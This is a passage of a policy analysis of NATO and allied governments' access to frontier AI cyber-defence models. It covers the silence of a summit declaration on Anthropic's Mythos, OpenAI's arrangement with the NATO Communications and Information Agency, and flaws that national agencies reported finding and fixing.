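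The third explanation, that access was a matter for direct talks with Washington, fits what governments were doing at the time. The allies had raised access at the G7 summit in June, where they could talk to the Commerce Secretary and the companies. The National reports that France had invited 12 technology leaders, several of whom had their own meetings with President Emmanuel Macron. The European Commission, which had pressed hardest for Mythos, represents the EU, which is not a NATO member. According to Axios, the White House no longer considered shared values and security interests enough to make a country an ally in AI, and looked instead at how partners could help the United States win the AI race. If so, NATO solidarity would have been a weak argument for access.

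This is a better explanation for why negotiations took place elsewhere than for NATO's complete silence, because NATO's leaders do comment on matters that national governments decide. The most convincing reason the declaration didn't mention access is that neither Washington nor the allies had a settled position. Caution about Trump probably made ambassadors less inclined to look for one. Earlier drafts of the declaration could test this. A deleted line on access would point to an objection, whereas drafts that never mentioned it would suggest that nobody had tried to include it.

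### NATO's use of OpenAI's models

On 17 November, during the NATO Edge conference in Izmir, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, disclosed that NATO's "core institutions" could use its advanced cybersecurity models under an arrangement with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports the company's statement.

The access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the programme combines the company's models with Codex, which connects them to a customer's code, testing tools and human reviewers. Defenders can use it to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm that a flaw is real and test a fix. Anthropic's partners use Mythos for similar work.

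NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 attempts at UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. That figure is a peak and counts raw input as well as output. A model working through a large program may read the same code many times, and each reading adds to the total. This usage shows that NATO was doing more than a small trial, but the figure doesn't measure how many flaws it found or fixed.

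The 2026 Crossed Swords exercise also used OpenAI's models. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia, organised the exercise and added training on AI agents to it. Participants made agents for cyber operations, put them to use and assessed how they performed, with an emphasis on human oversight. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) dates this work to November. Practising with a model in an exercise does not give participants' ministries access to it afterwards.

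NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, spoke on the record about the OpenAI work, whereas NATO's place in Project Glasswing rested on press reports that neither NATO nor Anthropic had confirmed. The OpenAI work may not have been new in November, since the Financial Times had reported in June that OpenAI was giving NATO access. If NCIA was already using OpenAI's models when the leaders met in Ankara, the alliance's own staff had less need of Mythos than the dispute suggested.

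NATO had not committed to one supplier. Browne said that data on how NATO used the models, and what they cost, would help the alliance "evaluate competing solutions" before deciding what to buy. NATO could still choose Anthropic, or a European company if one can compete. A choice between two American suppliers would still leave NATO exposed to a decision in Washington.

OpenAI said it was "fully committed" to NATO's principles for responsible AI, which date from the alliance's first AI strategy in 2021. Those principles concern how allies use AI, including whether the use is lawful and whether someone is accountable for it. They do not secure allies' access to AI, because a supplier that follows all of them could still have to stop deliveries if its government ordered it to.

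The NCIA arrangement changes less for member governments. They benefit when the agency makes shared networks safer, but access for NATO's core institutions does not let a Danish or Portuguese ministry check its own systems. Some national agencies have separate access to OpenAI's models. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) names several of the users and gives results for two.

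| User | Relation to NATO | Reported results with OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's core institutions, through NCIA | Part of NATO | No figures for flaws found |
| CERT Polska | Polish national team | Helped find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, since fixed |
| ANSSI and a German national agency | Agencies of member governments | None given |
| ENISA | EU agency | Four flaws in software used across EU institutions, since fixed |
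| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Ministry of a non-member | None given; defends civilian infrastructure |

ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber team, also used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. In Poland, researchers directed the work themselves and checked the findings on real equipment.

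When the Ankara summit opened, neither Poland's nor Germany's cyber agency was known to have used Mythos. By November, agencies in both countries had a strong American alternative, and the Polish team had used it to get flaws fixed in equipment that other countries also use. But they got it through their own arrangements with OpenAI, as did Ukraine, which is not a NATO member. Any other NATO member that wants such a model for its own ministries still has to ask an American company for it.
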